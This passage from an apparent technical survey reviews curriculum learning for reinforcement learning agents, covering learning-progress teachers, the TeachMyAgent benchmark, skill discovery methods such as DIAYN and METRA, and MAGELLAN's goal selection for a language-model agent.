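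A separate objection is that higher reward does not always mean new learning. Scheler, Niehues and Klink (2023), in *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning*, point out that a student may do better on an unfamiliar task just by reusing what it learned elsewhere. They think this is more likely when the reward rises from a low level, because simple habits can account for such a rise. Their method therefore puts every reward on a scale from −1 to 0 and compresses the low ones before calculating ALP:

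$$f_\alpha(x) = -\alpha\,(1 - e^{x/\alpha})$$

With α = 0.5, a rise from −1 to −0.8 counts as 0.03, while an equal rise from −0.3 to −0.1 counts as 0.13. The teacher therefore spends longer on easy tasks. On Stump Tracks, its students reached about the same level as ALP-GMM's, but sooner. This is weak evidence, since Scheler and colleagues ran their method only three times on these tracks and reported the best setting alongside a poor one. The 2021 variant of CURIOUS's rule instead gives more weight to progress on weak skills, so researchers disagree about which progress deserves the most practice.

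Researchers are still studying difficulty as a signal. Zhang and colleagues' play system uses difficulty and novelty to rank tasks that a language model proposes, and a 2026 experiment in the game Craftax compares difficulty directly with progress.

### The TeachMyAgent benchmark

*TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) compared eight teachers under the same conditions. Three track the student's progress (ALP-GMM, Covar-GMM and RIAC), two generate tasks by difficulty (Goal GAN and Setter-Solver), and one picks tasks at random. The other two start from a small set of tasks and gradually change it. One of them, Automatic Domain Randomization (ADR), comes from OpenAI's work on a robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube. ADR starts from a single task and widens its range whenever the student does well at the edge of that range.

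The first part of the benchmark uses five variations on Stump Tracks:

- Almost 80% of the tracks are impossible.
- Half of the tracks are trivial.
- The experimenters wipe the student's memory twice during training.
- The experimenters cut the task space into pieces and shuffle them, so that possible tracks lie scattered among impossible ones.
- The students have different bodies and learning algorithms.

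Romac and colleagues ran each variation with three levels of prior knowledge: none, the reward that counts as mastery (the mastery threshold), and that threshold plus the location of easy tracks. Goal GAN, Setter-Solver and ADR need the threshold to run. Training lasted 20 million steps, with 32 runs per teacher (128 for the mixture of students). The table gives the average percentage of 100 test tracks mastered, first with the teacher given only the threshold, then with it also given the location of easy tracks.

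| Teacher | Mostly impossible | Half trivial | Memory wiped | Scattered | Different students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 / 18 | 18 / 18 | 28 / 28 | 30 / 30 | 22 / 22 |
| ALP-GMM | 44 / 48 | 43 / 44 | 42 / 43 | 44 / 43 | 31 / 30 |
| Covar-GMM | 31 / 38 | 42 / 40 | 32 / 40 | 34 / 41 | 32 / 33 |
| RIAC | 21 / 25 | 21 / 22 | 34 / 38 | 38 / 38 | 26 / 26 |
| Goal GAN | 13 / 40 | 38 / 46 | 9 / 23 | 35 / 41 | 16 / 28 |
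| Setter-Solver | 25 / 28 | 36 / 34 | 34 / 37 | 32 / 35 | 25 / 24 |
| ADR | 8 / 45 | 22 / 33 | 21 / 40 | 17 / 17 | 16 / 32 |

The table leaves out Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning (SPDL). SPDL shifts training towards a bell-shaped spread of tasks, but the test tracks were spread evenly, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well the method works.

Knowing where the easy tracks are changes the ranking. With only the threshold, ALP-GMM came first in four of the five variations, while ADR and Goal GAN did worse than random choice in several. When ADR and Goal GAN could start from easy tracks, ADR came close to ALP-GMM when most tracks were impossible, and Goal GAN narrowly beat it when half were trivial. Goal GAN also led in three of the five variations after the first 5 million steps. Knowing the easy tracks helped ALP-GMM learn faster at first but hardly changed its final scores.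 Designers who can identify easy tasks can therefore reasonably choose among these methods. If they can't, they have good reason to use a method that selects tasks by learning progress, as ALP-GMM does.

Romac and colleagues attribute Goal GAN's failure after the memory wipes to its store of old goals, which had been of intermediate difficulty before the wipe but were far too hard afterwards. Setter-Solver also relies on difficulty, and it scored well above Goal GAN here, so Goal GAN's failure does not show that difficulty is a poor signal for a student that forgets. How quickly a teacher updates its estimates may matter more in this test than which of the two signals it uses.

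The benchmark has another problem as a comparison of the signals. After tuning, its version of Goal GAN tried each task only twice and counted it as intermediate if the success rate fell between 0.25 and 0.75. The student therefore had to succeed once and fail once, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its chance of success. ALP-GMM measures the same quantity on an unchanging task with pass-or-fail results. Much of the difference between their scores may therefore come from how they store and generate tasks.

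Three of the four people who wrote TeachMyAgent had also developed ALP-GMM, and they tuned every teacher on a type of track from the original ALP-GMM experiments. They tried about 70 settings for each teacher to make the comparison fairer, but a benchmark from another group would be stronger evidence.

### Three bodies on the Parkour track

The second part of the benchmark is harder. Parkour tracks have six parameters, which control the shape of the ground and ceiling, the hanging vines that some bodies can grasp, and the water level. Each run gives the student the body of a two-legged walker, a fish or a climbing chimpanzee, without telling the teacher which. The fish cannot survive long out of water and the other two cannot survive long in it, so a good track for one can be impossible for another. Most tracks are impossible for all three bodies. Teachers receive the mastery threshold but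 no easy starting point.

Romac and colleagues ran each teacher 48 times, 16 for each body, with each run lasting 20 million steps. They designed 100 test tracks for each body by hand. The table gives the average percentage of these tracks mastered.

| Teacher | Walker | Fish | Climber | All bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 42.7 | 36.1 | 0.4 | 26.4 |
| RIAC | 31.2 | 37.4 | 0.4 | 23.0 |
| Covar-GMM | 35.7 | 29.9 | 0.5 | 22.1 |
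| Goal GAN | 25.4 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 20.3 |
| Random | 27.3 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 16.9 |
| SPDL | 30.6 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 13.5 |
| Setter-Solver | 28.8 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| ADR | 14.7 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 |

The three teachers that follow progress ranked highest, and ALP-GMM was the only one that did significantly better than random choice throughout training. But it led Goal GAN by only six percentage points, and the standard deviations across runs were 26 and 30 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

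All the teachers failed with the climber. To check whether its body was unable to learn, Romac and colleagues gave it gentler terrain and almost no water. With tasks chosen at random, it then mastered more than 6% of the climbing tests on average after only 10 million steps, and 30% in the best run. So it could have learned on some tracks, but the teachers did not find them in the larger space. Until the student starts to improve somewhere, the differences between its rewards are mostly due to chance, and a teacher that follows progress can do little better than choose at random.

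## Discovering skills without naming goals: from DIAYN to METRA

In almost every system covered so far, an engineer described the possible tasks or outcomes before training began, for example as positions of a cube or heights of a hurdle. In unsupervised skill discovery, nobody specifies what the agent should achieve. The agent receives a number or short vector, called a skill, and learns to behave in a recognisably different way for each one.

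*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, a method that maximises the mutual information between the skill and the states the agent visits. Mutual information here measures how much can be inferred about the skill from a state. Skill discovery still typically relies on it, according to *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026).

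### A reward for being recognisable

DIAYN trains two networks together. The policy takes the skill as an input along with the observation. The discriminator estimates from a single state how likely each skill is. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent draws one of *K* skills, all equally likely, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. The policy acts. At every step, it earns more reward the more probability the discriminator assigns to the skill in use.
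3. Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm that also trained the walkers on obstacle tracks, updates the policy.
4. The discriminator trains on the visited states, with the skill in use as the right answer.

The discriminator receives states rather than actions because some actions have no visible effect. For example, an observer cannot tell how hard a robot is gripping a cup if the cup doesn't move.

The reward comes from the definition of mutual information. If *Z* is the skill and *S* a state the agent visits,

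$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid s) - \log p(z)\right]$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing the state, and $H(Z\mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The $K$ skills are equally likely, so $H(Z)$ is fixed at $\log K$. The agent can change only $H(Z\mid S)$, which it reduces by going to states that reveal which skill it is using.

Calculating the true probability $p(z\mid s)$ would mean summing over all states and skills, so DIAYN substitutes the discriminator's estimate, $q(z\mid s)$. On average, the logarithm of an estimated probability is never higher than that of the true one. The substitution therefore gives a lower bound:

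$$I(S;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the reward for one step. Training the discriminator tightens the bound, and training the policy raises it. Both networks' objectives improve when the skills become easier to tell apart, whereas in asymmetric self-play Alice gets more reward when Bob is slow.

The term $-\log p(z)$ is a constant, but without it every reward would be zero or negative, and the agent would do best by ending the episode as soon as possible, for instance by falling over. DIAYN also adds a small bonus for acting randomly. This pushes the skills apart, because a skill needs some distance from the others to stay recognisable despite random actions.

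### Ten skills and a ceiling

If the agent has ten skills, each with a probability of 0.1, the reward is $\log q(z\mid s) + \log 10$, using natural logarithms.

| Probability the discriminator gives the right skill | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0.10 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.61 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 2.29 |
| 1.00 | 2.30 |

Once the discriminator is always right, the agent receives a reward of log 10, or about 2.3, at every step for the rest of training. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), which describes an earlier method with a similar reward, interprets the average reward as the logarithm of the number of different options the agent has. By that reading, the agent now has ten options and can earn more only if an engineer gives it more skills. With 20 skills, the maximum reward would be log 20, or about 3.0.

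Once the reward reaches its maximum, it stays there, but the agent gains nothing by exploring further. Ten skills can earn 2.3 per step whether they stand on spots a few centimetres apart or walk to opposite ends of a building. The bonus for random actions helps, but only within limits. When Eysenbach and colleagues varied its size for a point moving in a box, a small bonus left large parts of the box unexplored, and a very large one made the skills hard to tell apart.

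Unlike DIAYN's reward, learning progress falls to zero on a mastered goal. DIAYN's reward is also used to train the policy, while learning progress determines what the agent practises. A CURIOUS agent still receives the maximum reward on a mastered module, but moves on because a separate signal, ALP, has dropped. DIAYN has no such signal, so each of the ten skills gets a tenth of the episodes throughout training, however well the agent performs it. DIAYN's permanent reward does help to maintain skills, since a skill that drifts towards another becomes harder to recognise and receives less reward.

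Reaching the ceiling can take a long time. With 20 skills on a simulated cheetah, Eysenbach and colleagues found that the skills kept becoming easier to tell apart throughout training. The cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive, and some of its skills scored at least 1,000 on the standard hopping task, for which it had received no reward. Ordinary algorithms trained on that task score 1,000 to 3,000. A four-legged "ant" did less well, walking in curves. None of its skills scored above 1,000 on the standard task of running forwards, about the score that an untrained ant gets for doing nothing.

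The skills were more useful as building blocks. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy to choose a skill every few steps, and it learned to take the cheetah over hurdles and the ant through five waypoints in order. This method did better than two standard algorithms and one with an exploration bonus. It improved further on the ant task when the discriminator received only the ant's centre of mass, so guidance from engineers about which differences mattered still helped.

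### METRA pays for distance

In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue that mutual information leads to limited exploration because it ignores how different two behaviours are. If every distance in the world doubled, the mutual information would stay the same. Their method rewards a skill for covering distance, measured in time.

METRA learns a map, φ, that turns each state into a point in a space of few dimensions. A skill *z* is a direction in this space, and the reward for a step from state *s* to state *s′* is how far the point moves in that direction:

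$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s)\rVert \le 1$$

Suppose *z* is (1, 0). A step that moves the point by (0.8, 0.6) earns 0.8, and a step that leaves it in place earns nothing. The rewards of an episode add up to the total movement in the chosen direction, $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^{\top} z$, because the intermediate positions cancel. A robot that waves a leg back and forth therefore earns nothing overall. Once ten skills had each reached a different pose and stood still, they would earn 2.3 per step from DIAYN and nothing from METRA.

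The constraint stops the network from inflating the reward by stretching the map. One time step can cover at most one unit, so two states that are ten steps apart can be at most ten units apart on the map. Because only states that take a long time to reach can be far away, the map's two dimensions have to represent whatever takes longest to change. For the ant and a simulated humanoid, Park and colleagues found that they represented position on the floor.

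METRA's reward also has a ceiling, of about one unit per step, but the agent must travel a long way to earn it. An agent that already runs at full speed in every direction gets no extra reward for learning anything else. More dimensions or a larger set of separate skills produced more varied behaviour, but engineers chose those numbers.

Neither DIAYN nor METRA gives the agent a reason to watch distractors, such as a moving cube it cannot touch. The agent draws its skill at random, so the cube's movements do not depend on the skill. They therefore don't help DIAYN's discriminator identify the skill, and they are as likely to lower METRA's reward as to raise it.

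### What METRA learned, and why

Park and colleagues tested METRA in five simulated environments. The cheetah agent received 18 numbers describing its body, and the ant agent received 29. In the other three environments (a quadruped, a humanoid and a kitchen with objects such as a kettle and a microwave), the agent received only colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. They compared METRA with 11 other methods: four skill-discovery methods (including DIAYN), six exploration methods, and LEXA, which explores where its predictions are uncertain and trains a goal-conditioned policy on the results. Most comparisons used eight runs per method.

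Park and colleagues measured the skills by running 48 chosen at random and counting the squares of floor the robot entered. METRA covered the most squares in most environments, and was the only method that learned to move the quadruped and the humanoid around from images. For the exploration methods, they counted every square visited at any time in training, a more generous measure, but METRA still came first in most environments. The exploration methods failed to cover the floor even with the ant, because it has almost unlimited unfamiliar joint positions to try.

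These results favour METRA partly because of how the experiments were designed. Floor coverage is close to what METRA is rewarded for, and it is a poor measure of skills that involve staying in one place. The experiments also used a coloured floor so that the robot could work out its location from an image.

Researchers disagree about why METRA works. Park and colleagues credit their switch from mutual information to a distance-based measure. In *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues show that METRA still approximately maximises mutual information when it learns its map. The standard bound on mutual information has one part that rewards movement matching the current skill and another that penalises movement matching randomly drawn skills. METRA's policy receives only the first part as its reward. Zheng and colleagues argue that the second discourages exploration.

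They used this account to build a simpler method, CSF, which performed about as well as METRA across six tasks with ten runs each. When they put the second part back into the policy's reward, CSF failed to discover skills for the ant. So mutual information may be a good way to learn the map, but both groups' results suggest that a policy needs more than mutual information to explore.

### Four-legged robots

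In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) used both methods on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. They divided its state into parts, such as position and turning rate, and gave each part its own skill and reward. Training used 2,048 simulated copies of the robot and finished within a day on one graphics card.

The table gives the variety of the skills over five runs (higher is better) and the results of a later test. In that test, a second policy used the skills to reach waypoints up to 15 metres away over rough ground within 30 seconds.

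| Source of the skills | Variety of positions | Variety of turning rates | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, one skill for everything | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3% |
| DIAYN, one skill per part | 1.36 | 1.81 | 4% |
| METRA, one skill for everything | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30% |
| METRA, one skill per part | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 8.78 | 1.03 | 80% |
| Hand-tuned walking controller | – | – | 87% |

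When one skill controlled everything, METRA's skills varied 25 times as much as DIAYN's in position, but DIAYN's varied five times as much as METRA's in turning rate. A robot can keep walking away from its starting point, but its turning rate is limited, so a reward for distance soon stops growing when applied to turning rate. Only the combination of the two methods produced plenty of variety in both. But its 80% success rate had a spread of 42 percentage points, so the comparison with the hand-tuned controller is imprecise.

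The robot also needed a reward for stable posture, separate from the reward for variety. Adding it reduced the share of time steps with forbidden thigh contacts from 4% to 0.03% and made the skills easier to distinguish. On the physical robot, an operator selected skills by hand, and ANYmal-D walked while tilting its body and turned while crouching. This demonstration did not include a scored comparison.

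In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), a Unitree A1 quadruped learned varied ways of walking directly in the real world. The researchers then tested how well it could reuse these skills after damage, and their method beat every alternative in five of nine simulated cases and three of five real ones. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (Rho, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used skill discovery to help a robot explore while it learned to cross obstacles, and adjusted the amount of exploration automatically. Simulated robots learned to crawl, climb, leap and jump off vertical walls, and a real one leapt over a gap.

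Skills that depend on other skills remain difficult to learn. When Cathomen and colleagues added a 10-kilogram box and a skill for its position, the robot seldom learned to walk up to the box and then push it, and often moved it by crashing into it. An agent using Active Model Babbling found longer chains of dependent skills by practising with each object separately and choosing among the objects based on its progress with each. Cathomen and colleagues instead varied the importance of each part of the state at random, and did not test whether choosing what to practise based on progress would have helped with the box.

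### Whether a skill is a goal

A DIAYN skill meets Colas and colleagues' definition of a goal, since the skill's number is the goal's parameter and the discriminator scores the behaviour. The agent also learns the scoring function, which CURIOUS could not do.

But such a skill, unlike an everyday goal, has no fixed content. Skill 7 might produce hopping early in training and diving later. Any state earns full reward as long as the other skills don't lead there, so the agent is not trying to bring about any particular outcome. It also picks its skills at random.

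Competence is therefore harder to interpret. In DIAYN, competence at a skill is how reliably the discriminator recognises it. If skill 4 drifts into the area that skill 7 occupies, competence at skill 7 falls even though the robot performs it exactly as before. Competence can also rise because the discriminator has improved. An agent that used learning progress on this measure to choose what to practise would respond to both changes. By contrast, a robot arm's distance from a fixed target depends only on what the arm did.

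A METRA skill has more content, since it means going as far as possible in one direction. It has no end point, so the agent can get better at it but never complete it. Park and colleagues nevertheless found an easy way to turn an ordinary goal into a skill. To reach a state *g* from the current state *s*, the agent uses the direction from one to the other on the map:

$$z = \frac{\phi(g) - \phi(s)}{\lVert \phi(g) - \phi(s)\rVert}$$

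The moving robots recalculated this direction at every step. Without any further training, METRA did better than LEXA, DIAYN and a distance-based predecessor on all five sets of goals that Park and colleagues tested.

DIAYN and METRA both keep the same skill for a whole episode. Cathomen and colleagues found that robots trained this way stuck to the first skill of an episode, even when the operator selected a new one. They suspect that the policy had learned to infer the skill from the robot's own state, and so continued what it was already doing. Changing the skill several times per episode during training solved the problem.

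### Choosing skills by progress

*Variational Intrinsic Control* already let the agent learn which skills to practise, but it favoured those that were easiest to recognise. In the version Eysenbach and colleagues tested, the agent chooses a skill that the discriminator typically recognises with probability 0.9 three times as often as one at 0.3. The favoured skill then gets more practice and pulls further ahead. The effective number of skills, initially 50, fell by a factor of ten. Because choosing skills by level of competence narrowed the agent's repertoire, DIAYN keeps all skills equally likely.

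Adding skills gradually is another option. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) reports that this did not help DIAYN or a related method, DISDAIN. The new skills mostly stayed near the starting point, where they crowded the old ones and made the discriminator less accurate. The paper's own method uses an existing skill to guide new skills into unexplored areas, which they then reached.

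Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization*, come closest to combining skill discovery with learning progress. They extend METRA with a generator that proposes skills and learns to maximise

$$Reg_k(z) = V_k(s_0\mid z) - V_{k-1}(s_0\mid z)$$

where $V_k(s_0\mid z)$ is the total reward the agent expects from skill *z* at training stage *k*, starting from state $s_0$. They call this regret, a term that usually means the gap between actual and best possible performance. As a formula, though, it is plain learning progress, with expected reward as the measure of competence.

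The formula keeps the sign, so the generator avoids skills the agent is losing. Zhang and colleagues found that using one generator at a time led to forgetting, so they kept several generators from earlier stages and drew skills from all of them. This returns the agent to older skills without the absolute value that CURIOUS uses. Two further terms push each new generator to differ from the earlier ones and to stay close to states the agent has reached, where its estimates are more reliable.

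They also changed what a skill is. It is now a point on the map, and the agent earns reward for getting closer to it:

$$r = \lVert z - \phi(s)\rVert - \lVert z - \phi(s')\rVert$$

A skill therefore has a target and a distance from it, much like the goals of the 2013 robot arm, except that the agent has learned the space in which that distance is measured. Zhang and colleagues report that their method was 15% better than existing methods at reaching goals in environments with many dimensions, without extra training. The map keeps changing as the agent learns, so some of the measured progress may come from changes in the map rather than better behaviour.

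*CODE-SHARP* (2026) writes each skill as a program that calculates a reward, which makes the skill's content explicit. Its instructions for selecting new skills favour simple ones until the agent has reliably learned the prerequisites of a more complex one, and then favour the complex one. This rule depends on how competent the agent is, not on how fast it is improving, so a single prerequisite that stops improving can hold back every skill that builds on it.

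## Choosing among thousands of goals stated in language: MAGELLAN, 2025

An agent whose goals are sentences, such as "grow a lion", can easily have tens of thousands of goals, because each new combination of words and objects is another one. MAGELLAN predicts learning progress from a goal's wording, so an agent can estimate its progress even on goals it has never attempted. Loris Gaven, Thomas Carta and colleagues describe the method in *MAGELLAN* and test it on a language-model agent.

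### Why counting results stops working

CURIOUS measured its competence by testing itself on a few modules. Testing each of 25,000 goals once every 1,000 episodes would add 12.5 million test episodes to a training run of 500,000 episodes.

Counting successes only on the goals the agent practises takes less computation. But 500,000 episodes spread over 25,000 goals allow only 20 attempts at each, which is barely enough to compare an older success rate with a newer one. Counting also misses transfer, where practice on one goal changes competence on another. An agent that learns to grow a carrot can probably also grow a tomato, but its record for tomatoes will still contain only old failures.

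Engineers can sort the goals into groups and pool the results within each group, as they did with CURIOUS's modules. Gaven and colleagues object that a group can hide differences between its goals, and that its record doesn't reflect what the agent learned from other groups. ALP-GMM finds clusters automatically, but it needs tasks described by a few numbers.

### Predicting success from the text of a goal

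The agent is Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. It receives a short text listing the goal, the visible objects and what it is carrying, and assigns a probability to each available action. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities according to whether the agent succeeds.

A second version of the same model predicts competence. Both versions keep the original weights frozen, and each has its own small set of additional weights that training can change. The competence model works as follows:

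1. It receives the text of a goal and its starting scene, and turns them into a list of numbers that represents them.
2. A small output network with 128 units converts this representation into a predicted probability of success, $C_\theta(g)$, where θ stands for all the weights that training can change.
3. The program compares predictions with results from the latest 5,000 episodes, drawing recent ones more often, and adjusts θ to reduce the error.
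4. It saves the new weights and keeps the last 100 versions.
5. It runs the oldest and newest versions on the same goal and takes the difference.

The error in the third step is

$$-\left[\,r\ln C_\theta(g) + (1-r)\ln(1-C_\theta(g))\,\right]$$

where *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After a failure, a prediction of 90% success gives an error of 2.3, while a prediction of 10% gives only 0.1. The last step gives absolute learning progress:

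$$ALP_t(g) = \lvert C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\rvert$$

The saved weights let the agent estimate its past competence on a goal it has just encountered. Suppose it has practised growing carrots but never tomatoes. If the two goals have similar representations, success with carrots also raises its predicted chance of growing tomatoes. That chance might be 0.30 under the old weights and 0.55 under the new ones, which gives an ALP of 0.25 before the agent has tried to grow a tomato.

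The agent then chooses goals in proportion to their ALP, except for a share that it chooses uniformly at random. This share falls from 100% at the start to 20%. The agent uses no episodes for self-tests.

Because MAGELLAN measures changes in a prediction, it can also count a correction to that prediction as progress. Before training, it predicts around a 0.5 chance of success for every goal. As it learns that a goal is impossible, the prediction falls towards zero, and the formula counts that fall as ALP even though the agent's ability has not changed. Choosing goals at random at first should limit the damage, because the agent is not yet relying on ALP when these corrections are largest. A constant error in the predictions does not affect ALP because it cancels out when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

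### Growing animals in Little-Zoo

Gaven and colleagues built Little-Zoo, a text environment, to test the method. The agent can pick up objects and combine them. Water makes a seed grow into a plant, a grown plant feeds a baby herbivore, and a grown herbivore feeds a baby carnivore. A goal consists of an instruction and a starting scene, so whether "grow lion" is possible depends on the scene.

There are nearly 20 million such goals, of which the experimenters sampled 25,000 for training.

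| Kind of goal | Share of goals | Fewest actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% | – |
| Grasp an object | 16% | 2 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 4 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 7 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 10 |

Some goals are obviously impossible, such as growing a desk. Recognising that others are impossible requires knowledge of how the environment works. For example, the agent cannot grow a coyote in a scene with water, a baby coyote and a baby cow, because there is no plant to feed the cow that the coyote needs to eat.

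Four methods of choosing goals were each tested in eight runs of 500,000 episodes. Among the methods that did not use expert-defined groups of goals, only MAGELLAN produced agents that reached a 90% success rate on all four kinds of achievable goal. The other two were choosing at random and counting results separately for each goal. Agents that counted results this way mostly repeated goals they had already encountered, got stuck on one kind before moving to the next, and never mastered the carnivore goals.

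A fourth method, which tracked progress in expert groups, learned faster than MAGELLAN. It had one group for each kind of possible goal and a fifth for all the impossible ones, so the experimenters had already separated out the impossible goals, which the other methods had to identify through practice. Gaven and colleagues attribute its speed to the uniform draws, which ignore progress and, in this method, picked a group at random instead of a goal. Once these draws make up 20% of practice, they devote 4% of all episodes to carnivores under the expert groups but only about 0.02% under MAGELLAN.

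MAGELLAN also depends on learning its own representation of the goals. When the experimenters froze the language model's original representation and trained only the output network, the agents got no further than growing plants. When the policy and the competence model shared their additional weights, the agents mastered growing herbivores but not carnivores.

### Predictions for unseen goals

The experimenters also tested each method's predictions on goals outside the training set. The table gives the average difference between predicted and observed success rates during training.

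| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Per-goal counting | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Per-goal counting has no results for an unseen goal, so it always predicts failure. It scored perfectly on carnivores because its agents never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN's predictions were close in accuracy to those based on expert groups, although it wasn't told which group a new goal belonged to. Both methods overestimated how well the agents would generalise to new carnivore goals.

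The competence model's representations suggest how it makes these predictions. Different kinds of goal were mixed together before training, but afterwards goals of the same kind lay close together, and many impossible goals clustered by what was missing from the scene, such as water.

### When every goal is replaced

Gaven and colleagues then tested whether each method could carry its estimates over to a new set of goals. They took one run trained with MAGELLAN and, at ten points 50,000 episodes apart, replaced all its goals with unseen ones of the same kinds. From each point, they continued training for 50,000 episodes with each of the four methods, using eight seeds per method.

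After 150,000 episodes, the agent was making rapid progress on carnivore goals. When the goals changed, MAGELLAN predicted similar progress on the new carnivore goals, so the agent practised those too. It did about as well as the method using expert groups and better than the other two methods. In several later tests, agents using random choice or per-goal counting lost some competence after the switch and did not recover it within 50,000 episodes.

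Here, the MAGELLAN agent kept practising the same kind of problem, although it could not return to any particular goal because all the earlier ones were gone.

In the test after 50,000 episodes, the agent had mastered grasping and growing plants but had not begun to succeed with animals. ALP was zero for every goal, so the methods that track progress had no signal to follow and all fell back on undirected search. The method that used expert groups again found the next learnable goals sooner, because it kept the impossible goals in a single group. If the search had stayed undirected for all 50,000 episodes, drawing uniformly over goals would have produced about 350 attempts at herbivores, compared with 10,000 from drawing uniformly over the five groups.

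ALP cannot distinguish the mastered goals from the animal goals, which are learnable but have not yet produced a success. The competence model predicts a high success rate for the mastered goals and a low one for the animal goals, but subtracting the old prediction from the new one to get ALP discards this information. The predicted success rate alone, however, could not separate difficult goals from impossible ones.

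The selection formula can favour an impossible goal when ALP values are close to zero but not exactly zero, because it uses only their relative sizes. If random fluctuations give one impossible goal an ALP of 0.002 and every other goal a much smaller one, the agent practises the impossible goal most.

The drive failed to persist. The signal disappeared after a tenth of the planned training, when the agent still had two kinds of animal to learn about. It returned once undirected search, which ignores progress, had produced some successes with herbivores, so at this point the agent depended on that search to make progress.

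The goal representations may have contained useful information. In a run that Gaven and colleagues plotted, once the agent had mastered plants, the animal goals already lay close to the mastered goals and almost separate from the impossible ones. A goal chooser could favour goals in that position, but they did not test this. Another approach is to ask a language model which goals prepare the agent for others.

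### Exploring from the end of a known skill

Undirected search can also be more productive if it starts where a known skill ends. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested this in ScienceWorld, a text simulation with household objects and elementary physics. The agent could learn to boil and freeze water in a kitchen. It had about 800 actions available at each step, and each episode lasted 30 steps.

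Goals were phrases such as "a substance called water", and the agent succeeded if the phrase appeared in the description of the room. After each episode, a program called the social peer listed which of 14 relevant goals the agent had happened to achieve. The agent added these to its own list of goals and learned from them through hindsight relabelling.

The simplest agent chose goals from its list at random. Teodorescu and colleagues added two ways to continue after an attempt. The agent could take five random actions or, with probability one half, pursue a second goal. A final version used both and favoured goals it reached some of the time, giving the most weight to those it reached half the time. The table gives average scores over ten runs. The hard goals are those that require the agent to obtain water first.

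| How the agent chose goals and continued | All goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| Random goals, then random actions | 80.2 | 59.1 |
| Random goals, sometimes a second goal | 63.6 | 38.2 |
| Random goals, both additions | 77.8 | 55.5 |
| Intermediate competence, both additions | 87.3 | 76.4 |

The last two rows differ only in how the agent chose its goals, so choosing by intermediate competence added 9.5 points. Results with this method also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 9. The gain on hard goals is larger but less certain, because scores there had standard deviations of about 37 and 44 points.

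Teodorescu and colleagues proposed learning progress as a rule for later work but did not test it, so their study does not show which of the two signals works better. In the zero-progress case in Little-Zoo, the agent's success rates were close to either zero or one, so intermediate competence would not have helped directly. The random actions at the end of an attempt might have helped, because an agent that has just grown a plant needs only a few more actions to feed it to an animal.

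Another experiment gave the agent its 14 real goals from the start, along with 100 nonsense goals made from invented substances, so nearly 88% of its goals were impossible, a higher share than in Little-Zoo. The agent chose among them at random and scored 67.7, which was not significantly different from the simplest agent's 71.9. Pursuing a nonsense goal still made the agent do varied things, and the social peer pointed out any real goals it achieved along the way.

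The peer's choice of goals mattered far more than the agent's. Without the peer's feedback, the score fell to 4.2. When the peer reported every goal the agent achieved, the agent collected about 50,000 goals, mostly trivial variations on how objects were arranged, and scored zero on the 14 that counted. Most of the useful selection therefore happened when the experimenters wrote the list, before the agent chose anything.

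### Learnable but dull tasks

Learning progress cannot do this kind of selection, which is why the Minecraft agents practised with a useless shovel. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns. Each pattern offers a little progress, so the agent could continue indefinitely while learning almost nothing useful.

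OMNI measures ALP by testing the agent at intervals. It then gives a language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others a person would find worthwhile and sufficiently new. OMNI multiplies the weight of every task the model doesn't pick by 0.001. If one new task and 90 dull variations have the same ALP, the new task gets 1.1% of practice without this filter and about 92% with it.

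Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They started with 15 tasks, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. They added 90 dull repetitions of these, such as collecting two or three pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks on which the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned if the agent's success rate on it reached 20%. The table gives the medians over ten runs.

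| Method | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Success rate on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress with interest filter | 82 | 14 | 78% |

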